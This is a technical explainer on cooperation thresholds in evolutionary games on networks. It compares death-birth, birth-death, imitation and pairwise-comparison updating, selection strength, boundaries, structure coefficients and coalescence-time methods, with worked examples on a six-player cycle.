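# How update rules, selection strength and boundaries change cooperation thresholds in evolutionary games on networks

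## Cooperation games on networks and the choices a model makes

Evolutionary game theory studies mathematically how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Much of the field is about cooperation, here meaning accepting a loss so that somebody else gains. Cooperation occurs in organisms from microbes to humans, yet the simplest models of selection predict that it dies out. One way to explain its survival is to drop the assumption that everybody meets everybody. If individuals interact only with a few neighbours, cooperators who happen to be next to each other give most of their help to one another, and they may do well enough to persist.

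These models place each individual on a node of a network (a "graph" in mathematics), and linked individuals interact. Research on them grew quickly after Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated cooperators and defectors on a lattice in 1992. Studies typically derive a threshold for how large the benefit of cooperation must be, relative to its cost, for cooperation to succeed. In the best-known example, *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found that selection favours cooperators when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of neighbours each individual has. This result assumes that an individual dies first and its neighbours then compete for the empty place. When birth comes first, the same team found that no ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperators.

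### Two games and the well-mixed baseline

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

Analytic work mostly uses the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the player on the left are:

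| Donation game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

Lattice simulations often use the weak prisoner's dilemma. Its only adjustable parameter is the temptation T > 1, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

| Weak prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | T | 0 |

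The word "weak" refers to the right-hand column, where both choices give a payoff of 0 against a defector, so a player loses nothing by cooperating. Many papers, including Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, write b for the temptation, which is easily confused with the benefit b of the donation game.

A threshold in the temptation T has no exact translation into a benefit-to-cost ratio, because no donation game with a positive cost matches a weak prisoner's dilemma with T above 1. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, rescale the donation game by dividing every payoff by b − c. Mutual cooperation then has a payoff of 1, the temptation becomes b/(b − c), and an exploited cooperator gets −c/(b − c). That last payoff is zero, as in the weak prisoner's dilemma, only if c is zero,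 and in that case the temptation is exactly 1.

Both games have the same outcome in a well-mixed population, where any two individuals are equally likely to meet. Suppose a fraction x of a very large population cooperates. In the donation game a cooperator earns xb − c on average and a defector earns xb, so the defector is ahead by c whatever x may be. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, put these payoffs into the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows when it earns more than the population average:

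dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff) = −c x(1 − x)

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture, so cooperators die out from any starting mixture. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn x and defectors earn xT. The defectors' advantage, x(T − 1), shrinks as cooperators become rare but stays positive.

### One time step on a network

On a network, each time step begins with every player playing the game against its neighbours. But in Szabó and Tőke's model, players also play against themselves, so a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 5 instead of 4.

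A model must also combine the payoffs from a player's games, either by adding them up (accumulating them) or by averaging them over the player's neighbours. *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium*, which models cells in a tissue, uses averages, so a cooperating cell's payoff is b times the share of its neighbours that cooperate, minus c. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, point out that there is no canonical method. On a regular network, where every player has the same number of neighbours k (its degree), accumulated payoffs are k times the averaged ones for everybody, and Maciejewski and colleagues show that the choice only rescales the strength of selection. On irregular networks the choice can change the result, because accumulation gives well-connected players an advantage and averaging can remove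 the boost that such networks otherwise give to cooperation.

The next step converts payoff into fitness, the number that governs how likely an individual is to reproduce or to serve as a model for others. Two conversions are common:

- linear: fitness = 1 + δ × payoff
- exponential: fitness = e^(β × payoff)

The 1 in the linear form stands for everything else that affects success. Some papers write 1 − w + w × payoff instead, which is equivalent with δ = w/(1 − w). The linear and exponential forms are nearly equal for small δ and β. At larger values the linear form can become negative, but a chance of reproducing cannot be negative. For example, a payoff of −2 makes the linear form negative when δ exceeds 0.5. McAvoy and colleagues prove that only the exponential form meets a short list of requirements, including that an equal bonus for all competitors should not affect who wins.

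### Five update rules on a six-player cycle

The rules differ most in the last part of the step, the revision. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* classifies death-birth and birth-death updating as genetic processes, and imitation and pairwise comparison as cultural ones, though Allen and Nowak (2014) note in *Games on graphs* that any of these rules can be read either way.

In this example, six players numbered in order form a ring. Players 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, and players 4, 5 and 6 defect. Each player accumulates its payoffs, with b = 3, c = 1, and δ and β both equal to 0.1.

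| Player | Strategy | Accumulated payoff | Averaged payoff | Linear fitness | Exponential fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.49 |
| 1 and 3 | cooperate | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| 4 and 6 | defect | 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 5 | defects | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The two groups border each other in two places, between nodes 3 and 4 and between nodes 6 and 1. Strategies pass only between neighbours, so they can change only at these borders. The first three rules use linear fitness.

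Under **death-birth updating**, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. If player 3 dies, cooperator 2 (fitness 1.4) competes with defector 4 (1.3), and the defector wins with probability 1.3/2.7 = 0.481. If player 4 dies, cooperator 3 (1.1) competes with defector 5 (1.0), and the cooperator wins with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524. Each player has a one-in-six chance of dying and there are two fronts between cooperators and defectors, so cooperators gain a place with probability 0.524/3 = 0.175 and lose one with probability 0.481/3 = 0.160.

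Under **birth-death updating**, one of the six players reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Cooperators gain a place when the offspring of player 1 or 3 replaces a neighbouring defector. The six fitnesses add up to 7.2, so this happens with probability 2 × (1.1/7.2) × ½ = 0.153. Defectors gain a place when the offspring of player 4 or 6 replaces a neighbouring cooperator, which has probability 0.181.

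Under **imitation updating**, a random player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, again with probability proportional to fitness. If chosen, player 4 becomes a cooperator with probability 1.1/(1.3 + 1.1 + 1.0) = 0.324, and player 3 becomes a defector with probability 1.3/(1.1 + 1.4 + 1.3) = 0.342.

**Pairwise comparison.** A randomly chosen player copies a randomly chosen neighbour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff))). This formula, known as the Fermi rule, comes from statistical physics. Player 4 (payoff 3) copies player 3 (payoff 1) with probability 0.450, and player 3 copies player 4 with probability 0.550. Each is paired with the neighbour across the front only half the time, which halves both probabilities.

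Under **deterministic imitation**, each player copies whoever has the highest payoff among its neighbours and itself. Player 3 copies player 2, whose payoff is 4, and stays a cooperator. Player 4 has no neighbour with a payoff above its own 3, so it stays a defector. The pattern never changes. The exact wording of the rule matters, because if players left themselves out of the comparison, players 4 and 6 would both switch to cooperation, and five of the six players would cooperate after one round.

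| Rule | Chance of one more cooperator | Chance of one fewer | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 0.175 | 0.160 | 0.92 |
| Birth-death | 0.153 | 0.181 | 1.18 |
| Imitation | 0.108 | 0.114 | 1.06 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.075 | 0.092 | 1.22 |
| Deterministic imitation | 0 | 0 | none |

The first three ratios agree with the general formulas for cycles that Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) derive in *Evolutionary games on cycles*. The formulas also explain the pattern. Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, only the players at the front affect the ratio, and there the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 1. Under death-birth updating, the two neighbours of an empty place compete to fill it, so one of them is always a step back from the front. That player has two cooperating neighbours if it is a cooperator and none if it is a defector. Imitation updating also counts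 the front-line player's own fitness, which with these payoffs is enough to make selection favour defection.

This disagreement depends on selection. When δ and β are zero, gains are exactly as likely as losses under all four random rules, which then differ only in speed, and Allen and Nowak treat them as the same process. The disagreement also depends largely on the network, since Ohtsuki and colleagues find the death-birth, birth-death and imitation rules almost equivalent in an unstructured population.

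A single step does not determine the threshold, however. With the same payoffs and death-birth updating, the ratio of loss to gain rises from 0.92 to 1.125 when only one cooperator is left on the ring. Whether selection favors cooperation depends on every stage between the first cooperator and the last defector.

### Selection strength, timing and edges

Selection strength, set by δ and β in the formulas above, is how much payoffs affect copying or reproduction. Physicists more often use the noise K, which is 1/β in pairwise comparison. In the example, the probability that player 4 copies its poorer neighbour is 0.45 when β is 0.1, 0.12 when β is 1, and about two in a billion when β is 10. Weak selection is the limit in which payoffs barely disturb random drift. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify it by arguing that any one game is only one of many influences on an individual's success. It also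 makes the mathematics tractable. In an infinitely large population, selection strength would only change how fast things happen, but *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that in finite populations, results from weak selection do not generally carry over to stronger selection. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, give a visual example from a lattice of 10,000 players with T = 1.7. At β = 0.01 one strategy soon takes over, while at β = 0.1 the two coexist in a fluctuating mixture.

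The timing of updates is a separate choice. With synchronous updating, all players revise their strategies at once, using the same round of payoffs. With asynchronous updating, they revise one at a time. In the asynchronous scheme of *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002), a generation consists of as many single updates as there are players. If b is lowered to 1.5 in the six-player example and imitation is deterministic, the rule favours defection for both players 1 and 3. Synchronous updating switches them at the same time, which leaves player 2 isolated. If updating is asynchronous, one of them switches first, and this changes its payoff and those of its two neighbours before the next player decides.

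A periodic boundary joins opposite sides of the network, turning a line into a cycle and a square lattice into a torus, so all players occupy equivalent positions. An open boundary leaves edges, where players have fewer neighbours. Cutting the link between players 6 and 1 removes one of the two fronts, raising player 1's accumulated payoff from 1 to 2 and lowering player 6's from 3 to 0. The network is also no longer regular, so the choice between accumulating and averaging payoffs, which was harmless on the cycle, starts to matter.

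Modellers often make these choices by convention or convenience. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) uses a deterministic rule as the standard process for its lattice and runs the Fermi rule in additional experiments. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, observe that natural populations do not follow a strict sequence of one birth and one death, and argue that whether structure promotes cooperation "should not hinge on a simplifying assumption". Work on the order of births and deaths continues in *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies populations where some steps follow the death-birth order and the rest the birth-death order.

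The general question is which of these choices change the predicted threshold, and when the change matters. Some changes may reflect a real feature of a population, such as whether individuals who help each other also compete for the same place. Others may disappear when a modeller replaces one convenient assumption with another that is equally reasonable.

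## What a cooperation threshold measures

Researchers define the success of cooperation in at least five ways, so two correct results for the same model can give different thresholds.

- A lone cooperator does better than a neutral mutant. One cooperator appears at a random place among N − 1 defectors. Its fixation probability ρC is the chance that cooperation eventually spreads to the whole population. Without selection this chance is 1/N, so the criterion is ρC > 1/N.
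- A lone cooperator does better than a lone defector. The criterion is ρC > ρD, where ρD is the chance that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators.
- A cluster of cooperators grows. From a given arrangement, the next update is more likely to add a cooperator than to remove one.
- The long-run share of cooperators stays above zero.
- Full cooperation is stable in an infinite population. If a very small fraction of defectors appears among cooperators, that fraction shrinks.

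When mutations are rare, the population almost always consists of a single strategy, and occasionally a mutant takes over. If ρC is larger than ρD, the population spends more than half of its time in full cooperation. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, extend the criterion to frequent mutations by asking whether cooperators make up more than half of the population on average over time.

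The long-run share is harder to define. In a finite population with random updating and no mutation, one strategy eventually disappears, so the share ends at 0 or 1. A mixture can last a very long time before then, as *Public goods games on any population structure* notes, and lattice simulations usually report the share during this period. *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients* (Durrett, 2014) avoids the problem by using an infinite lattice, where cooperators and defectors coexist if the process has a statistical equilibrium containing infinitely many of both.

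Cooperation can be stable in an infinite population and still fail the fixation criteria, as Ohtsuki and Nowak point out. The payoffs are R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating against a defector and T, as before, for defecting against a cooperator. In one of their examples, R = 10, S = 1, T = 9 and P = 3. Cooperators in an infinite well-mixed population resist a few defectors because 10 is more than 9. But in a large finite one under weak selection, ρC > ρD requires R + S > T + P, which fails because 11 is less than 12. The condition for ρC > 1/N, known as the one-third rule, is R + 2S > T + 2P, which also fails because 12 is less than 15.

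### A cluster that grows but rarely takes over

Two criteria conflict in the six-player cycle from the previous section. Under death-birth updating, the block of three cooperators is more likely to gain a member than to lose one, so cooperation succeeds by the cluster criterion.

To find the fixation probability, let γ₁ be the ratio of loss to gain with one cooperator, γ₂ the ratio with two, and so on up to γ₅. Then

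ρC = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂γ₃γ₄γ₅)

The five ratios are 1.125, 1.034, 0.919, 1.051 and 1.067, so cooperators have the advantage only when there are exactly three. The formula gives ρC = 0.150, below the neutral value of 0.167, and ρD = 0.179, above it. Even a population that starts with the block of three ends in full cooperation with probability 0.492, slightly below the neutral value of 0.5.

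On a very long cycle this conflict disappears under weak selection, because nearly all stages have a long block of each strategy. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* confirms that the boundary between two clusters then moves in a strategy's favour under the same condition that gives that strategy the higher fixation probability.

### The structure coefficient

Thresholds for different games are easier to compare under weak selection. Tarnita and colleagues prove that ρC > ρD, or its version for frequent mutations, holds exactly when

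σR + S > T + σP

The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. It measures how much encounters between like strategies count relative to encounters between unlike ones. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1.

In the proof, δ is tiny, so only terms proportional to δ matter, and each contains exactly one payoff. The condition must therefore compare weighted sums of the four payoffs. Swapping the names of the two strategies cannot change the process, so R and P must have the same weight, and so must S and T. σ is the weight of R and P divided by the weight of S and T. The weight of S and T has to be positive, which Tarnita and colleagues expect in most cases. The proof also requires that either births or deaths occur at the same rate for everybody, whatever their payoffs. Birth-death updating does not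 meet this requirement, though death-birth updating does, but Durrett proves the condition for both rules on infinite lattices with three or more dimensions.

In the donation game, R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The condition becomes σ(b − c) − c > b, or b(σ − 1) > c(σ + 1). If σ is above 1, this means

b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1)

If σ is 1 or less, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to favor cooperation. This happens with birth-death updating on a cycle, where Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition corresponds to σ = (N − 2)/N.

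In the weak prisoner's dilemma, R = 1 and both S and P are 0, so the condition is simply T < σ.

These two results let us convert a threshold in b/c into a threshold in T, even though neither game is a rescaled version of the other. If the network and update rule are the same, the threshold measured in one game determines σ, which determines the threshold in the other. With asterisks marking threshold values, T* = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1), and the same formula with T* and (b/c)* swapped converts back.

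For death-birth updating on large regular graphs, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). Substituting this gives b/c > k, which the next section derives, and the following thresholds:

| Neighbours (k) | Donation game: b/c above | Weak prisoner's dilemma: T below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 7/5 = 1.40 |
| 8 | 8 | 9/7 ≈ 1.29 |

The harsher the environment is for cooperation, the higher the threshold in b/c and the lower the threshold in T. When k is large, a given change in b/c also corresponds to a smaller change in T. For example, lowering T from 9/7 to 1.24, a small step on most simulation plots, raises the equivalent b/c from 8 to about 9.3.

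For a finite population with rare mutations, Tarnita and colleagues give σ = ((k + 1)N − 4k)/((k − 1)N). With 100 players who have four neighbours each, σ is 1.61 and the b/c threshold is 4.26, compared with 1.67 and 4 in a very large population.

### What the conversion does not cover

The conversion relies on weak selection. On a large cycle with death-birth updating, Ohtsuki and Nowak find that weak selection favours cooperators if 3R + S > T + 3P, which has the required form with σ = 3. When fitness equals payoff, the condition is R(R + S) > P(T + P). This condition multiplies payoffs, so no single σ can represent it.

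The mutation rate must also be the same in both games. For a network of six players with three neighbours each, the formula for rare mutations gives σ = 1, while Tarnita and colleagues' simulations with a mutation rate of 0.1 suggest 0.937.

Nor can σ determine whether cooperators and defectors coexist, because it only identifies the more common strategy. Coexistence requires the full set of payoffs. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* uses an approximation, due to Ohtsuki and Nowak, in which a large regular network under weak selection behaves like a well-mixed population with corrected payoffs. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator facing a defector gets an extra amount m, and the defector loses the same amount:

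m = ((k + 1)R + S − T − (k + 1)P)/((k + 1)(k − 2))

For the weak prisoner's dilemma with k = 4, m is (5 − T)/10. Full cooperation is stable if a cooperator among cooperators earns more than an invading defector. This requires 1 > T − m, or T < 15/11. A few cooperators can spread among defectors if m is positive, or T < 5. Between these two values of T the strategies coexist, and cooperators make up a share (5 − T)/(10(T − 1)) of the population. That share is one half at T = 5/3, which is also the threshold given by σ. Applying the one-third rule to the corrected payoffs gives the threshold for ρC > 1/N.

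The table compares all five criteria for death-birth updating with k = 4. For the cluster criterion, it uses a straight boundary between cooperators and defectors on a square lattice.

| Criterion | Donation game | Weak prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation is stable | b/c > 4 | T < 15/11 ≈ 1.36 |
| ρC > ρD | b/c > 4 | T < 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| ρC > 1/N | b/c > 4 | T < 25/13 ≈ 1.92 |
| A straight boundary advances at the next update | b/c > 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | T < 19/5 = 3.80 |
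| Long-run share stays above zero | b/c > 4 | T < 5 |

Four of the criteria agree in the donation game because cooperating costs c whatever the partner does, so one strategy's advantage over the other does not depend on how common each is. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) show in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* that the two fixation criteria coincide in this game on every network under weak selection. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs nothing against a defector, which helps cooperators when they are rare.

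The lattice example of Wang and colleagues used T = 1.7, which lies between two of these thresholds. In the limit of weak selection, the approximation predicts that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant but less likely than a lone defector. Whether cooperation "succeeds" at T = 1.7 therefore depends on whether a paper compares the cooperator with a neutral mutant or with a defector.

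Even in the donation game, the straight boundary is a special case, because every cooperator on it has three cooperating neighbours and is unusually well protected. Under weak selection, random drift soon roughens the boundary and removes much of this protection, so if cooperators advance at the next update, that is poor evidence that they will eventually take over.

The threshold T = 5/3 is exact for large regular graphs with k = 4 under weak selection, but the values for stability, coexistence and ρC > 1/N are less certain because the approximation ignores loops in the network. For the infinite cubic lattice, where k = 6, Durrett's formulas and that paper's estimates of random-walk probabilities imply that full cooperation is stable below T ≈ 1.24, cooperators hold a majority below 1.4, and they die out above roughly 2.1. The corrected-payoff approximation for k = 6 gives the same majority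 threshold, but it puts the stability threshold at 1.21 and the extinction threshold at 7, more than three times the value from Durrett's formulas.

### How the starting state enters

Analytic work on fixation usually starts with one randomly placed mutant. Lattice simulations often start with a random half-and-half mix, and some studies prepare a cluster by hand.

Under deterministic imitation, this choice can determine the result. A lone cooperator in the weak prisoner's dilemma earns 0 while its neighbours earn T, so it switches to defection at the first update and ρC is zero for every T. But on a square lattice with four neighbours, each member of a two-by-two block of cooperators earns 2, and the block grows if T is below 2.

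Under weak selection the starting state matters much less. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, calculates the effect of selection when n cooperators start at random places. With death-birth updating, the chance that they take over is

n/N + δ × [kn(N − n)/(2N(N − 1))] × [(b/k − c)(N − 2) + b(2/k − 2)]

plus terms too small to matter when δ is tiny. The neutral benchmark is now n/N. The first bracket is always positive, so the second determines whether selection helps or harms cooperators, and it does not contain n. One random mutant and a random half-and-half mix therefore have the same threshold, b/c = k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), as long as N is larger than 2k. The size of the effect does depend on n. With 100 players, selection shifts the takeover probability about 25 times as much from a half-and-half start as from a single mutant, which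 makes the shift easier to detect in a simulation.

A prepared arrangement can have a different threshold from a random one. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, derive an exact formula for death-birth updating that covers every possible starting arrangement:

(b/c)* = k(Nxy − u)/(Nxy − ku − kv)

Here x and y are the initial shares of cooperators and defectors. The chance that a randomly chosen player cooperates and a random neighbour of theirs defects is u. The chance that the chosen player cooperates and the player reached by two random steps from them defects is v. If the denominator is zero or negative, no ratio is high enough.

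On a cycle of ten players, one cooperator gives a threshold of 2.67. Three cooperators in a block lower it to 2.35, but three placed at least three steps apart raise it to 3. Clustering lowers the threshold because it reduces contact with defectors, which lowers u and v.

These differences vanish as the population grows. Neither u nor v can exceed 2xy, so if N grows while k stays fixed, the terms containing N outweigh the rest and the formula approaches k. Chen and colleagues prove that this convergence is uniform, so on a large enough regular graph the threshold is close to k for all starting arrangements at once. Infinite lattices need a different definition of success, since a finite group of cooperators is a vanishing share of the population. In the version Chen describes, which other mathematicians have proved, any finite region eventually contains only cooperators and stays that way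 if b/c exceeds k and infinitely many cooperators are present at the start.

On small graphs, the threshold can depend strongly on how many cooperators there are at the start and where they are placed. Chen and colleagues give one regular graph on which selection never favours a single cooperator, however large b/c is, but favours a particular group of cooperators once b/c exceeds 42. On another graph, a single cooperator has a threshold of 28, and adding more cooperators in certain places makes the threshold infinite. Under birth-death updating, weak selection opposes cooperation from every mixed starting state on every regular graph.

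## Thresholds under random updating and weak selection

The rule b/c > k comes from a short calculation. Without selection, all four random update rules amount to copying random neighbours, and weak selection slightly biases this copying. The calculation therefore first finds how cooperators and defectors are arranged when payoffs do not matter, then checks whether cooperators in that arrangement earn more than their competitors. All four rules produce the same arrangement, but they differ in which players cooperators compete with.

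### Pair approximation

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived their thresholds with pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and ignores larger patterns. According to Wang and colleagues, the method assumes that the population is infinite, every player has k neighbours, and the network has no triangles, so no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. Zukewich and colleagues note that the method is exact on an infinite tree, a network without loops.

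Let x be the share of cooperators. A random neighbour of a cooperator is a cooperator with probability q(C|C), and a random neighbour of a defector is a cooperator with probability q(C|D). Random copying does not change x on average, because a cooperator is as likely to replace a neighbouring defector as the other way round. Only the small payoff bias moves x in a consistent direction. But random copying changes who is next to whom at every update, so q(C|C) and q(C|D) settle long before x has moved noticeably.

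To find the settled arrangement, let r = q(C|C) − q(C|D), which measures how strongly neighbours resemble each other. Take two neighbours, A and B, just after A has copied somebody. With probability 1/k, A copied B, so the two now match for certain. Otherwise A copied another neighbour, who is two links away from B. Pair approximation assumes that resemblance weakens by the same factor at each link, so over two links it is r². In the settled state the update leaves r unchanged on average:

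r = 1/k + ((k − 1)/k) × r²

The solutions are r = 1/(k − 1) and r = 1. For k above 2, the second describes a population in which neighbours always agree, so that there is no border between the strategies left to study. The first gives

q(C|C) = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1)

which is the formula in Wang and colleagues' review, slightly rearranged. With four neighbours and half of the population cooperating, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's. If only a tenth of the population cooperates, the figures are 40% and 7%. The gap is one third in both cases.

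Now suppose that a player dies under death-birth updating. Each neighbour competing for the place had the dead player as one neighbour and has k − 1 others. Among those others, a competing cooperator has on average (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperator than a competing defector has. The dead player treated both of them alike, so it makes no difference. With payoffs added up over all games, the cooperator receives b more than its rival and pays c to each of its k neighbours:

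cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff = b − kc

Selection favours cooperation if this is positive, which means b/c > k. The threshold equals the number of neighbours because the total cost of cooperating grows with k, while the advantage of one extra cooperating neighbour does not depend on k or x.

### Who competes with whom

Under birth-death updating, a player's offspring replaces one of its own neighbours. What matters at a border is therefore whether the cooperator on one side earns more than the defector next to it. The cooperator still has, on average, one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours, which is worth b. But the defector's remaining neighbour is the cooperator itself, which gives it b, while the cooperator's remaining neighbour is the defector, which gives nothing. The two benefits cancel:

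cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff = b − b − kc = −kc

This is negative for every b, so no ratio is high enough. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) explain in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* that, under birth-death updating, helping a neighbour raises the chance that the neighbour will replace the helper.

Pairwise comparison has the same outcome for the same reason. A player compares its payoff with one neighbour's, so the comparison is again between a cooperator and a defector who play against each other.

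Imitation updating mixes the two kinds of competition. The neighbours of the revising player compete with one another, as under death-birth updating, but the revising player's own strategy competes too. A cooperator thus meets its direct neighbours as rivals in two ways: they may convert it, and they may keep their own strategy when it could have converted them. In the full calculation, competition between players two steps apart has weight k and competition between direct neighbours has weight 2. Cooperation succeeds if

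k(b − kc) + 2(−kc) > 0

which simplifies to b/c > k + 2.

| Rule | Rivals | Condition for cooperation | Threshold for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Players two steps apart | b − kc > 0 | 4 |
| Imitation | Both kinds | b − (k + 2)c > 0 | 6 |
| Birth-death | Direct neighbours | −kc > 0 | None |
| Pairwise comparison | Direct neighbours | −kc > 0 | None |

For imitation with k = 4, the equivalent condition in the weak prisoner's dilemma is T below 1.40.

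The names "death-birth" and "birth-death" suggest that the order of events is what matters, but this is only half of the explanation. Both rules assume that fitness affects births and that deaths are random. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also examines the two opposite cases, where fitness protects players from death and births are random:

| First event | Second event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
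| Random death | Birth in proportion to fitness | Same as death-birth |
| Random birth | Death, less likely for fitter players | Same as death-birth |
| Birth in proportion to fitness | Random death | None |
| Death, less likely for fitter players | Random birth | None |

A threshold exists when fitness affects the second event. The first event has already fixed a location, and the candidates for the second are all neighbours of that location, so they are typically two steps apart. When fitness affects the first event, the whole population competes at once. The winner then replaces a random neighbour, or a random neighbour replaces the loser, and the net effect at each border depends on the two players it separates.

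A modeller who chooses birth-death updating thus assumes that individuals help the same individuals they compete with. In populations where this is true, the model predicts that there is no threshold for cooperation.

### Exact thresholds from coalescence times

Pair approximation does not show how far a finite network with loops departs from these results. Allen and colleagues avoided the approximation in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* by tracing strategies backwards in time. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, which got it from one of its neighbours, and so on. Without selection, each source is a random neighbour, so the chain is a random walk through the network.

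Two players' chains eventually meet at a common source. The expected time until they do is the coalescence time τ(i, j). At each backward step, one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour. This gives one equation for each pair of players:

τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ × [average τ between i's neighbours and j + average τ between i and j's neighbours]

When i and j are the same player, τ is zero. The equations are linear and have exactly one solution on any connected network.

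Allen and colleagues prove that τ(i, j) is also the expected number of time steps during which i and j have different strategies when a neutral process runs forward from one mutant at a random place. Coalescence times therefore give how often players at a given distance have the same strategy, which pair approximation had to estimate.

Let tₙ be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a random walk of n steps, so that t₀ = 0. (On an irregular network, the walk starts at a player chosen in proportion to its number of links.) Let D be the expected duration of the whole process. Players n steps apart then agree for a time D − tₙ. Under death-birth updating, weak selection favours cooperation if

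−c(D − t₀) + b(D − t₁) > −c(D − t₂) + b(D − t₃)

The left-hand side describes a cooperator. It pays c the whole time, and it receives b from a neighbour whenever that neighbour cooperates too. The right-hand side describes a player two steps away, the kind of player with which the cooperator competes for places. That player pays c while it is a cooperator. Its own neighbours are three steps from the first cooperator, and they give it b while they cooperate. D cancels, leaving

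(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

The numerator reflects how much more often the cooperator pays the cost than its rival does, and the denominator reflects how much more often the cooperator receives the benefit. If t₃ is not larger than t₁, the cooperator does not receive the benefit more often than its rival, so no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favor cooperation.

The six-player cycle from the first section is small enough to solve by hand. On a cycle of N players, the coalescence time of two players at distance d is d(N − d), so with six players it is 5, 8 and 9 for distances of 1, 2 and 3.

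- One step always leads to a neighbour, so t₁ = 5.
- Two steps lead back to the start half the time and to distance 2 otherwise, so t₂ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4.
- Three steps lead to distance 1 with probability ¾ and to distance 3 with probability ¼, so t₃ = ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 9 = 6.

The threshold is 4/(6 − 5) = 4. In the earlier example b/c was only 3, which explains why a lone cooperator did worse there than a neutral mutant. The theory also gives the size of the effect:

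ρC = 1/N + (δ/2N) × [b(t₃ − t₁) − c t₂]

plus terms that are negligible for small δ. This formula uses averaged payoffs, so the example's δ of 0.1 with accumulated payoffs becomes 0.2. The result is 1/6 + (0.2/12) × (3 − 4) = 0.150, which agrees to three decimals with the value obtained earlier from the full sequence of gains and losses.

The method depends on weak selection because the ancestral chains must be random walks. In *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, Evilsizor and Lanchier (2015) describe weak selection as random copying in most updates and payoff-based copying in a few. They study the case where every update depends on payoffs, for which the backward method no longer works. The method remains useful for moderately weak selection, since Allen and colleagues' simulations agree well with the formula when cooperating reduces fitness by up to 2.5%.

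### Regular networks of finite size

Finding the threshold on a regular network does not require solving for every pair. Two walkers can occupy N × N combinations of places, and in N of these they are at the same place. Because the network is regular, all combinations are equally common in the long run, so the walkers are together 1/N of the time and meet every N steps on average.

Lengthening the walk between two players by one step normally reduces their coalescence time by 1, since one step of the journey is over. The exception is a walk that has returned to its starting point. There the coalescence time is zero, and the next step separates the walkers, who then need N − 1 further steps on average to meet. Writing pₙ for the probability that an n-step walk ends where it began,

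tₙ₊₁ = tₙ − 1 + N pₙ

A walk of zero steps is always at its start, so p₀ = 1. One step never leads back to the start, so p₁ = 0. After two steps the walk is back if it retraced its first step, so p₂ = 1/k. Hence

- t₁ = N − 1
- t₂ = N − 2
- t₃ = N + N/k − 3

and the threshold for death-birth updating is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

This is Chen's formula from the previous section in a different form, and it applies to every regular network, including cycles and square lattices on a torus. The threshold exceeds k by 2k(k − 1)/(N − 2k), so the correction for a finite population grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours. There is no finite threshold once k reaches N/2.

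The same values of t show what happens when direct neighbours compete. The comparison is then with a player one step away, and the condition becomes b(t₂ − t₁) − c t₁ > 0, or

−b − (N − 1)c > 0

Under pair approximation the benefits cancelled exactly. In a finite population, a larger benefit slightly harms the cooperator because the cooperator helps its neighbour, so the neighbour receives help a little more often than the cooperator does.

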